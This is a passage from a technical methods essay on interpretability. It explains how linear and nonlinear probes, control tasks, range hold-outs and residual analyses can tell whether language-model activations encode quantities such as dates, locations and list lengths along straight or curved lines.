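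Transforming the target can also hide a real bend. The semicircle's first coordinate, sin(πz/2), increases steadily from one end to the other. If a researcher uses it as the target, the linear probe becomes perfect and the gap of 0.014 disappears. The comparison then gives the same result for the semicircle as for the logarithmic line, although only the line is straight.

A gap that remains under every increasing transformation is more informative. On a straight encoding with distinct values, the position along the line always rises or always falls with z, so some transformation brings the gap to zero if there is no noise. No increasing transformation can do this for the full circle, because any linear reading of it both rises and falls over one turn. A persistent gap is therefore evidence of a bend, but finding no gap is not evidence that the encoding is straight.

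### Too little data, noise and a narrow range

In practice, a nonlinear probe often performs well below the best it could achieve. On the headlines in Llama-2-7b, the MLP's R² was 0.467 and the linear probe's was 0.564. The linear probe had 4,097 parameters, and the MLP had about 1.05 million, or 37 for every headline. Having too few headlines for that many parameters can't be the whole explanation, because the MLP did slightly better than the linear probe on the same headlines in Llama-2-13b, where it had even more parameters. The date signal was also weaker in the smaller model, which makes it easier for an MLP to fit noise.

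Other studies report the same problem:

- Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan had about 6,000 essays. On the smallest embedding model, with 0.3 billion parameters, the MLP's agreement score was 0.415 and the linear probe's was 0.659.
- *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe for detecting false answers in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. The MLP was ahead in ten of 18 comparisons, by at most 0.030 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In its worst case it scored 0.699 against 0.893.
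- In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), an MLP did worse than a linear classifier on vectors that only record which words a caption contains.

Overfitting can hide a real advantage of the MLP. If a bend raised the MLP's score by 0.014 and overfitting lowered it by 0.020, the linear probe would score higher. Simulation can show whether this is likely. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) generate two classes of points on a sphere and compare linear and nonlinear probes with a third detector. This detector is given the true class centres and measures distances to them along the sphere, which gives an upper bound on what a probe could gain from the curvature. A researcher could do the same for a continuous quantity by simulating a semicircle with the same number of items, number of dimensions and amount of noise as the real data. If the MLP can't beat the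 linear probe there, its failure to do so on real activations is little evidence that the encoding is linear.

Noise can also create a gap between the probes when the encoding is perfectly even and straight. Suppose z is uniform between −1 and 1, and the activation has one useful coordinate, equal to z plus noise that is uniform between −½ and ½. The best linear probe multiplies this coordinate by 0.8 and has an R² of 0.8. If the coordinate is 1.3, the linear estimate is 1.04, which is outside the range of z. A coordinate of 1.3 only occurs when z is between 0.8 and 1, so a nonlinear probe can learn to return 0.9. Corrections like this near both ends raise R² to 0.8125. The gap of 0.0125 is almost as large as that of the noiseless semicircle.

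Very heavy noise has the opposite effect. If the noise is Gaussian and much larger than the curve, the best estimate of z is close to a linear function of the activation, whatever the curve's shape. A small gap between the linear and nonlinear probes is therefore especially weak evidence of a linear encoding when the quantity is poorly decoded, as with locations in New York City.

The gap between the probes also shrinks when z covers a narrow range, whether the gap comes from bending or from uneven spacing. On the logarithmic line, the gap is only 0.008 for values from 50 to 100. A study of headlines from a single decade could easily miss a bend that would be obvious over a century.

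### Matching the capacity of the probes

An MLP with a million parameters can follow a curve, unlike a linear probe, but it can also memorise more. Training both probes on only the first few principal components can narrow this gap in memorisation. With 20 components, a 256-neuron MLP has about 5,600 parameters. However, this step removes directions of low variance, which may contain the bend. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) instead subtracts each probe's accuracy on random labels before comparing the two.

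White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) went further in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* and gave the linear and nonlinear probes exactly the same number of parameters. They started from the structural probe, which looks for a sentence's grammatical tree in its word activations. Two words are one step apart in this tree if one directly depends on the other, and further apart otherwise. The linear version learns a matrix B so that the distance ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖ between the transformed activations of words i and j approximates the number of steps between them. An algorithm then rebuilds the tree by connecting all the words with links of the shortest total length.

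The nonlinear version keeps the matrix B but replaces the distance with one derived from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the squared distance is

d² = 2 − 2·exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

White and colleagues tested the probes on multilingual BERT in Basque, English, Finnish, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The RBF probe recovered more of the correct links than the linear probe in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 percentage points, and every improvement was statistically significant in permutation tests. A polynomial kernel was worse than the linear probe in four languages, and a sigmoid kernel was worse in all six. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

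The two probes have the same number of parameters, so extra weights don't explain the RBF probe's better result, but this doesn't establish that the encoding is nonlinear. The RBF distance always increases with ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖, so it is the linear probe's distance on a different scale. The algorithm that rebuilds the tree uses only the order of the distances, so both probes would produce the same tree if they had the same B.

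The improvement must come from training, which found a better B when it used the RBF distance. White and colleagues say this is probably because the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close neighbours, which determine the links. The RBF probe beat the linear one in only three of the six languages when measured by rank correlation over all pairs of words. A linear map that gives the better trees exists in every language, but training with the original objective did not find it.

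## Control tasks and random baselines

A probe's high score may reflect what it memorised from its training set rather than how the activations are organised. Control tasks measure how well a probe does when it can only memorise.

### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed the method for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. No rule connects the words to these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and recalling its tag.

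Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
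| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the control task, so memorising may explain its small advantage on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not help, but a much smaller hidden layer did.

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The linear probe had slightly lower accuracy on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found that control accuracy dropped substantially for three probing methods when a model with random weights replaced the trained one.

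### Replies from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected selectivity as a way to choose probes. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between the label T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activation is known. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate. They also objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

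"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes comparing the information in an activation with the information in something simpler computed from it, such as the identity of the word. In multilingual BERT, the activations gave more information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors did in only five of eleven languages. They gave more information about grammatical relations in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent.

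Pimentel and colleagues accepted that, on their view, a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT. BERT's activations almost certainly determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Mutual information also doesn't measure shape. The even line and the semicircle both give every value of z its own point, so without noise they hold the same information about z.

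*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard the information is to extract by calculating how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to convey the probe. One version sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each block to compress the next. A strong pattern shortens the message because the probe learns it from few examples.

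On ELMo's word embeddings, the MLP probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3 percent) than on the real one (93.7 percent). However, the description length was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control labels. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of ten probe settings, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Zhu and Rudzicz connected the two approaches in 2020 by splitting a probe's loss into H(T) − I(T; R) plus the probe's error. A low loss therefore requires both informative activations and a probe that can use them.

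Description length also applies to continuous quantities. If the probe's errors are roughly Gaussian, using the probe saves about −½·log₂(1 − R²) bits per value, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the probe. The saving is 3.0 bits for the semicircle and 1.2 for the logarithmic line, so the curved encoding again scores higher than the straight one.

### Four controls for a continuous quantity

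Researchers can adapt control tasks and related baselines to regression in at least four ways.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | Permute z across the training items | The score comes from overfitting or from trying many layers and settings |
| Random value per entity | Give each entity one random z, in training and test items alike | The probe recognises entities and recalls their values |
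| Untrained network | Probe the same architecture with random weights | The input and the architecture make z readable without training |
| Input-only features | Probe word counts or fixed word vectors | The wording of the input gives z away |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels. The R² on test items should then be around zero or below. Each shuffle should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty.

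Some shuffles preserve part of the labels' structure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives each sequence the full set of labels from another, which preserves any dependence on position. This would suit a character count, which rises along every line. Across ten permutations on a parity task, the control probes' average accuracy stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997.

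*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that keeps the success rate at each position in a chain of reasoning but randomises which questions succeed. A probe can do well on it only by predicting each position's success rate. A study of dates could similarly shuffle the years within each category (songs, films and books) to measure how much of a probe's score comes from telling the categories apart.

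Shuffling values within groups can also reveal that an encoding consists of separate groups. A control probe trained and tested on values shuffled within each block of ten has a lower R² than the real probe, by 0.020 on the even line and 0.016 on the semicircle. On the ten separate groups, the two probes have the same R² because the real probe used only group membership.

Assigning each entity a random value is an informative control only if the same entity, or a closely related one, appears in both training and test items. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* for linear regression probes on two Pythia language models. One target was a token's log-probability, a measure of how common it is in a large text collection. They gave each distinct token a random value from the real distribution and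 measured selectivity as the difference in held-out R² between the real and random targets.

No token appeared in both the training and test sets, so memorising could not help the control probe. Its expected R² is therefore about zero or lower, and selectivity adds little to the held-out R², which reached 0.886 for this target in Pythia-1B. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* has much the same design, with one activation for each name, so assigning each name a random value would amount to shuffling the labels. Assigning each artist a random year would be more useful, because if songs by one artist fell into both sets, the control's R² would show how much a probe could gain by recognising the artist.

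Wang and colleagues also found that a probe can get a low R² because its constant term is undertrained. Their targets, token log-probabilities, averaged −6.93, and training ended before the constant term reached that value. The median R² in Pythia-410M was −2.99, even though the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the targets. Subtracting the average from the targets before training raised R² to 0.83. Ridge regression with an exact solution and an unpenalised constant avoids the problem.

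An untrained network is an especially useful baseline for checking an MLP's advantage over a linear probe. In *Emergent World Representations*, which probes a network for the state of an Othello board, the linear probe's error rate at the seventh layer of the untrained network was 28.7 percent and the MLP's was 26.2 percent. In the network trained on random legal games, the rates were 22.2 and 1.7 percent. The MLP's capacity alone can't explain its 20.5-point advantage on the trained network, because the same kind of MLP had an advantage of only 2.5 points on the untrained one.

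An untrained network can still make a quantity easy to read, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed with random features. The result also depends on which weights are random. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above them, and part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent. Much of the score therefore did not depend on training those layers.

The input alone can reveal a place's location through the language or spelling of its name, without any computation by the model. *World Properties without World Models* tested this with fixed word vectors. The similarity between a place's name and certain individual words correlated at up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude, although none of those words gives a coordinate.

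### Ridge and MLP probes on time-series models

In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes with random-label and permutation controls. They studied nine pretrained networks that forecast numerical series, using artificial series with known parameters. Each parameter dataset had 131,070 training series. The linear probe (ridge regression) and the nonlinear probe (an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 or 256 units) received the same activations.

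The score was the correlation between the probe's estimate and the true parameter, divided by the correlation that a well-informed statistical estimator achieved from the same noisy series. The comparison covered 19 combinations of model and parameter.

| Parameter | Models | Median linear score | Median MLP score | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation frequency | 9 | 0.636 | 0.708 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
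| Seasonal dependence | 9 | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.029 | 0.115 |
| Trend slope | 1 | 0.372 | 0.363 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

The control probes' predictions correlated with the control labels at 0.142 at most, which is about 2 percent of the variance, so memorising is unlikely to explain the MLP's gains. The same predictions correlated with the true parameters at up to 0.29. Yang and colleagues treat this correlation as a separate check for leakage, but it could also have another cause. If the activations vary mostly along directions that carry the parameter, many arbitrary weighted sums of them will correlate with it.

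The gains don't show that the encodings are curved. Yang and colleagues drew the oscillation periods evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 2.5 to 4,096 time steps, but trained the probes to predict frequency itself. If a model stored the logarithm of frequency on a straight line, a linear probe would reach a correlation of only 0.77, and an MLP could score higher. The nine linear scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.76. Uneven spacing could therefore explain the gain for frequency.

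An input-only control, a linear probe on the raw series, recovered the trend slope almost perfectly, so a high score for slope may mean only that the model preserved its input. The control scored zero for persistence, which is how strongly each value depends on the previous one, while probes on the models' activations scored 0.91 to 0.98. Persistence depends on products of neighbouring values, which a linear probe can't compute from the raw series. An untrained network might also make those products readable, so this control alone doesn't show that the result comes from training.

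### Why curved encodings pass

The four controls test where a probe's score comes from, and a curved encoding can pass them as easily as a straight one. If the control R² is zero, selectivity equals the decoding fit, which can be higher for a curved encoding than for a straight one.

A closer analogue of the original control task does depend on shape. For a quantity such as a character count, many tokens share each value, so the value can play the role that the word plays in Hewitt and Liang's design. Each of the N values receives a random number, and the probe has to predict that number for new tokens. Without noise, and with equally frequent values, the expected R² is

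d / (N − 1),

where d is the embedding dimension. A function of N values can vary in N − 1 independent ways around its average, and a linear probe can reproduce d of them.

With 100 values, this gives 0.01 for both straight encodings, 0.02 for the semicircle and the parabola, and 0.09 for the separate groups. Such small differences would be hard to measure in a real model. Random numbers jump from one value to the next, whereas a gentle bend mainly helps a probe predict functions that change smoothly.

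### Smooth functions of z as controls

The difference between a straight and a curved encoding is much larger when the probe is trained to predict z². On the even line, the probe can only fit a multiple of z plus a constant. If z is distributed symmetrically about zero, it is uncorrelated with z², so the R² for z² is 0. On the parabola, z² is a coordinate, so the R² is 1.

The table gives the noiseless R² for z, z² and the cubic 5z³ − 3z. These three functions are uncorrelated when z is spread evenly from −1 to 1. The logarithmic line here starts at zero, as in the earlier calculation that gave 0.75.

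| Encoding | z | z² | 5z³ − 3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even line | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Semicircle | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.014 |
| Parabola | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten separate groups | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The logarithmic line is straight but still scores 0.14 for z², so a positive score for z² doesn't prove that an encoding bends. The sum of the scores for z and z² is more reliable. On a straight encoding, the probe can read only one function g(z), apart from scaling and shifting, and the squared correlations of g with mutually uncorrelated functions can't add up to more than 1. The sum is 0.89 on the logarithmic line and 1.98 on the semicircle. If the rest of the activation is independent of z, a sum clearly above 1 on held-out items rules out a straight encoding, whatever its spacing.

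A sum below 1 is inconclusive because noise can hide a bend. Suppose we add noise with variance 0.3 to each coordinate of the semicircle. The R² falls to 0.62 for z and 0.24 for z², and their sum of 0.86 no longer rules out a straight line. A test that uses only z² would also miss a bend in some other function of z. Modell's Manifold Probe searches over all smooth functions of z, so we don't have to guess which one to test.

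If the target is z² and z runs from 0 to 1, the even line gives an R² of 0.94 because z and z² rise together. Centring z removes this correlation when its distribution is symmetric. Otherwise, the researcher should regress z² on z and use the residual as the target.

A probe may also be able to read z² from another feature of the activation. If works from the middle of the date range are better known than the rest, a probe could predict z² from how well known each work is. Wang and colleagues' results for token frequency suggest that models hold this kind of information in a linearly readable form. Running the input-only control on z² as well as z would catch some of these cases, as would matching early, middle and late items for how often their names appear in text.

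## Testing a probe on values it was not trained on

A random split hides curvature because the training and test items cover the same range of values. If a linear probe fits dates from 1900 to 2000 well in training, it will usually fit new dates from that century too, even if the encoding is curved and the probe only approximates it. A range hold-out is a harder test, in which the researcher trains the probe on one part of the range, such as dates before 1950, and tests it on another, such as later dates.

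A linear probe predicts z accurately wherever the centroid curve advances at a steady rate along the probe's weight vector, and training ensures this only within the training range. Outside that range, the rate stays the same if the centroids lie on an evenly spaced straight line, whereas on a bending curve it can change enough that the probe fails.

### Half a semicircle

Take the semicircle (sin z, cos z), with z from −π/2 to π/2, and train a probe on the half from −π/2 to 0. Without noise, the least-squares solution is

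ẑ = 0.752 sin z + 0.752 cos z − 0.785.

The probe's R² is 0.999 on the half it was trained on, and a random test set from that half would give the same score. At z = 0, the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, and the probe's estimate is −0.03. At z = π/2, the sine is 1 and the cosine is 0, and the estimate is again −0.03, although the true value is 1.57. Between these points, the estimate rises to 0.28 and falls back. Over the held-out half, the estimates have no correlation with z, and R² is −1.87.

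A probe trained on the whole semicircle would learn ẑ = 1.27 sin z, which does well everywhere. Training on only one half gives different weights because another combination of the two coordinates fits that half better.

The next table shows the results for all five artificial encodings of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, again without noise. The probe is ridge regression with a very small penalty. The correct average in the last column is 95.5.

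| Encoding | Trained on 1–50: estimate at 50 | Trained on 1–50: estimate at 100 | Trained on 1–90: average estimate for 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even line | 50 | 100 | 95.5 |
| Logarithmic line | 40 | 50 | 71.5 |
| Semicircle | 49 | 49 | 84 |
| Parabola | 50 | 100 | 95.5 |
| Ten separate groups | 45.5 | 25.5 | 45.5 |

Estimates that rise and then fall as the true value increases are better evidence of a curved encoding than estimates that are too low. The logarithmic line is straight, yet its estimates are far below the true values, so low estimates alone don't prove that an encoding is curved. The semicircle's estimates rise to 59 and then fall to 49, which no straight encoding with its values in order can produce if the rest of the activation is independent of the number.

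For the separate groups, the probe predicts the average of its training values for every held-out number. This happens because each new group has its own direction, and no training item led the probe to put weight on that direction.

### Noise and the parabola

The parabola passes the test in the table because its first coordinate is exactly z. A little noise changes this. Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate, and train on z from −1 to 0. In this half z² falls steadily as z rises, so the probe can reduce the noise by combining both coordinates:

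ẑ = 0.567z − 0.365z² − 0.095.

This has an R² of 0.93 on the training half, but at z = 1 the average estimate is only 0.11.

Noise also lowers the estimates on the evenly spaced line, though much less. With the same noise and training range, the average estimate at z = 1 is 0.84. When the noise is independent of z, the average estimates still form a straight line, but its slope is the probe's R² in the training range (here 0.89) instead of 1. Researchers should therefore plot the average estimate against the true value and check whether the slope stays the same beyond the training range. If they only compared the estimates with the true values, they would count the effect of ordinary noise as a failure.

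A curved encoding can also extrapolate fairly well if the held-out values are close to the training range. In a simulation with two quantities, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on points within 0.8 of the centre of a square and tested them on points further out. The R² was 1.000 for the trained network, whose activations formed a flat plane, and 0.892 for the untrained network, whose activations formed a saddle. Both had an R² of 1.000 on a random split. Without the flat network for comparison, 0.892 would look like a success.

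### List lengths in chat models

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on list lengths outside its training range. They asked chat models how many words were in a bracketed list and recorded the activation at the last position before the answer. They trained a ridge probe on 320 lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on 200 lists of 11 to 15. At every layer, the probe's average estimate was about 9.9 for each of the held-out lengths, and no estimate rounded to the right number.

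Ait Hou and colleagues found that the probe did much better when they left out only one length at a time. For each length from 11 to 14, a probe trained on all the other lengths predicted it correctly more than 70 percent of the time. They conclude that list length can be read approximately linearly within the trained range, but that no single direction tracks it indefinitely.

The two results together are better evidence of a bend than either is alone. If the encoding were straight, a probe trained on 3 to 10 should also have worked past 10, since it would read the same position along the line as the probes that succeeded on 11 to 14. An encoding in separate groups doesn't fit either, because the estimates for 11 to 15 would then have been near 6.5, the average training length.

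The departure from a straight line may be a jump rather than a smooth curve. The numbers from 10 to 15 all begin with the digit 1, and the model is about to write its answer, so a probe that partly reads the first digit would place 11 to 15 close to 10. But the estimates were just as flat at layer 4, where the model has probably not yet prepared its answer.

### Countries, states and centuries in Llama-2

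*Language Models Represent Space and Time* has the best-known range hold-outs, which it used to test whether the map its probes produced was in the model or came from the labels. Suppose the model has a nearly orthogonal direction for membership of each country. A probe can weight each direction by its country's latitude, so that it predicts the latitude of the country's centre for every place in that country. The predictions look like a map, but the model only stores which country each place is in, and the probe learned the positions of the countries from its training labels.

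Gurnee and Tegmark trained a series of probes, each with one block of data left out, such as a country or a century. They measured proximity error, which for a given item is the share of items whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. A perfect score is 0 and random guessing gives 0.5. With this measure, an error of 500 km counts for more on the crowded east coast of the United States than in Siberia.

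In a second test, they left out a whole type of entity, such as natural landmarks or books. The table gives both sets of results for Llama-2-70b.

| Dataset | Block left out | Error with block in training | Error with block left out | Error with entity type in training | Error with entity type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
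| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for world places more than doubled when the probe was trained without any places from the same country, but it stayed far below chance. The probe generally put held-out countries and states in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned a spatial feature and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees.

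This result rules out a code made only of unrelated country directions. With such a code, the probe would put every held-out country at the same default position, as it does with the separate groups, and the direction from the centre would carry no information. The result doesn't rule out a nested code, in which places also have directions for larger regions such as continents. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this possibility.

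The artificial groups show how a nested code could produce the observed pattern. If we add one direction shared by all numbers from 1 to 50 and another shared by all numbers from 51 to 100, the average estimate for the held-out group 91–100 rises from 45.5 to 66. This happens because training on the other groups leads the probe to associate the upper half's shared direction with larger numbers. The estimate is on the correct side of the centre but still far from the group's true average of 95.5.

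The semicircle's estimate of 84 for the same numbers is also on the correct side but too low. An estimate that is off in this way could therefore come from nested groups, a curved encoding, uneven spacing or noise. Karkada and colleagues later found that language models represent geographic maps as curved sheets, so curvature probably explains some of the displacement. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured something closer to nested groups, a mesh with several levels of detail in which the model represents each place as a combination of its nearest reference points at every level.

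For New York City, the probe's error on a borough left out of its training data was close to chance, at 0.433 in the largest model and 0.47 in the two smaller ones. The models may encode little more about these places than which borough they are in.

The error for historical figures rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. This is good evidence against a code made only of unrelated century directions, but weak evidence that the encoding is straight, because most centuries have other centuries on both sides and the probe only has to interpolate. If a researcher leaves out the numbers from 46 to 55 on the semicircle, the noiseless probe is still off by little more than 1. Leaving out a block in the middle of the range mainly tests for groups, and testing for a bend requires leaving out a long stretch at one end.

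Another way to test whether a probe relies on group membership is to check whether it can order the items within each group. *World Properties without World Models* subtracts each country's or century's average from both the predicted and the true values, then correlates the remainders. A code that contains only group membership scores zero. Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B were better than averaged word vectors at predicting where places are and when people died, but mostly because they put items in the right country or century. All the representations ordered items poorly within those groups. The linear probe for world places in Llama-2-7B therefore recovers a coarser map than one might expect from its R² of 0.881.

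### Moving a probe to another type of entity

Leaving out entity types instead tests whether the types share an encoding. The model could have one direction for the latitude of cities and an orthogonal one for the latitude of landmarks, and a probe trained on both would add them together. If so, a probe trained without landmarks could not predict their latitude, and its error would be near 0.5. The errors in the table are well below that, so the types share at least part of their encoding. This test doesn't distinguish a line from a curve, because a probe could also get low errors if cities and landmarks shared a curve.

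The error rose most for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. Rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the works in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest the estimates were shifted because the types of work are not spread evenly over time.

Such shifts can make a probe fail on a held-out range, and the failure can be mistaken for curvature. If the early works are mostly books and the late ones mostly films, a probe trained on the early works is tested on a new type of entity as well as new dates. Testing each type separately avoids this. Researchers can also refit the probe's constant and scale on a few held-out items while keeping its direction fixed.

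In an extreme example, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on the vision model DINOv3 to find the positions of people and animals in pictures drawn in one style, then tested them on pictures in another. The average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65, but R² fell as low as −58.8 because the activations had a different scale in the new style. The probe's direction carried over much better than this R² suggested. After they rescaled the estimates using half of the new pictures, R² was 0.16 or 0.31, depending on which style the probes were trained on.

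### Beliefs about an average in Llama-3.2

*The Shape of Beliefs*, by Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire, moves probes along a curve in smaller steps. The prompts were long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, Llama-3.2-1B's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, so the model had inferred the distribution's mean and standard deviation. The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, kept the standard deviation at 100, and recorded the activations at the commas.

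In plots of the leading principal components, the activations for different means formed a smooth curve. Changing the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500 gave another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Sarfati and colleagues found similar shapes in other Llama models and in models from the LFM and OLMo families.

They then trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify which of the nine means had produced the list. They treat its weight vectors, one for each mean, as a linear field probe and report four findings:

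- The classifier's accuracy on test items rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15.
- The weight vectors for neighbouring means were similar, and the similarity decreased smoothly with distance.
- A blend of the vectors for 300 and 400 partly resembled the vector for 350.
- A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 at layer 0 also worked on nearby pairs of means, but its accuracy fell towards chance on more distant pairs.

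Sarfati and colleagues interpret the last finding as a sign of curvature. On the semicircle, a probe trained on two neighbouring points has a direction that runs along the curve there. For a pair of points an angle α further along, the separation in the probe's direction is multiplied by cos α. Suppose noise limits the probe to 90 percent accuracy on its original pair. With the threshold refitted for each new pair, accuracy falls to 74 percent at 60 degrees and 50 percent at 90 degrees. At 120 degrees it is only 26 percent, because the order of the two points along the probe's direction has reversed.

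A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 has its threshold near 325, so it would label both 600 and 650 as the higher value and be right half the time, even if the encoding were perfectly straight. In the example with 90 percent accuracy, the score on an evenly spaced line would drop to 55 percent on the next pair. *The Shape of Beliefs* describes applying the trained probe to new pairs and doesn't mention refitting the threshold, so the transfer result alone is weak evidence of curvature.

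### Other reasons for local transfer

A probe can fail to transfer between pairs of values on a straight encoding, even with a new threshold for each pair. On the logarithmic line, 10 and 20 are much further apart than 90 and 100. With the same noise everywhere, a probe that tells 10 from 20 with 90 percent accuracy tells 90 from 100 with only 58 percent accuracy. More noise at some values would also lower accuracy. Doubling the noise would reduce 90 percent to 74 percent, even if the encoding's shape stayed the same.

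The researcher can distinguish these causes from a bend by training a new probe on the distant pair and comparing it with the transferred one. On the logarithmic line, the new probe also scores 58 percent, because the direction is the same and the values are close together. On the semicircle, it scores 90 percent, far better than the transferred probe. Sarfati and colleagues' classifier was highly accurate, which shows that distant means were still easy to read. Crowding and noise alone therefore probably can't explain a fall to chance, though the fixed threshold still could.

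The comparison can be wrong if the noise changes in shape as well as size. The best direction for separating two groups of activations depends on the noise as well as the displacement between the groups, because a good probe gives less weight to noisy directions. If the noisy directions change with z, the best probe's direction will change even if the centroid curve is straight. Comparing the displacements between neighbouring centroids avoids this problem.

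A probe can also do worse on new values because the input contains less information about the quantity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the kind of data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest R² that any method could achieve from the same input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. After subtracting the part that simpler inputs could predict, Garg calculated that the probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before.

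How a quantity is encoded may also depend on what else the activation represents. Sarfati and colleagues tried to reconstruct the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding displacements along the curve for each, but the results didn't match the real activations. The curve for the mean therefore changes with the standard deviation, so a probe trained at one standard deviation may fail at another even if the mean stays within the training range.

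When the mean of a prompt's distribution switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. Activations from this period don't belong to the curve for a standard deviation of 100, so a transfer test should use prompts in which the model's predictions have settled.

Sarfati and colleagues' steering experiment is stronger evidence of a curve than their transfer test. Moving activations in a straight line from the average activation for 300 towards the one for 700 made the model's predictions too spread out when their mean reached 500, while moving them along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

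## Structure left in the activations after the linear fit

A researcher with data for the whole range can also look for a bend in two kinds of residual from a linear fit. The decoding residual is the probe's error, the true value z minus the estimate ẑ. The encoding residual is what remains of the centroid curve after subtracting the best linear function of z. Probing studies usually report only the size of the decoding residual, as R², but the encoding residual is much more informative about shape.

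### The probe's error

On the semicircle (sin z, cos z), with z from −π/2 to π/2, the best linear probe is ẑ = 1.27 sin z. Its error, z − ẑ, is zero at z = 0, −0.11 at z = π/4 and 0.30 at z = π/2, with the signs reversed for negative z. A plot of the error against z is S-shaped. The error accounts for only 1.4 percent of the variance in z, so it barely lowers R², but random errors would not form this pattern.

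A pattern in the error shows that the linear fit is missing something, but doesn't show what. On the logarithmic line, with z from 0 to 1, the best probe is ẑ = 0.75 + 0.25 ln z. Its error, z − ẑ, is 0.25 at z = 1, −0.15 at z = 0.25, and positive again near zero, where the estimate falls without limit. The line is straight, so this pattern comes only from the uneven spacing of values along it. A linear probe makes no error on the parabola, which is curved, because it can read z from the first coordinate.

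Noise also tilts the plot by pulling the estimates towards the average. A tilt is therefore not evidence of a bend, and the researcher should look for curvature around the tilt.

The plot is also useless if the probe has fitted every point. Cacioli trained a probe with 4,096 weights on activations for only 26 magnitudes, and R² was 1.0 at every layer. The plotted errors have to come from items the probe did not see in training.

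### What the line leaves of the centroid curve

The encoding residual comes from a regression in the other direction, which predicts every coordinate of the centroid curve from z:

r(z) = φ(z) − a − zv, with v = Cov(φ, z) / Var z.

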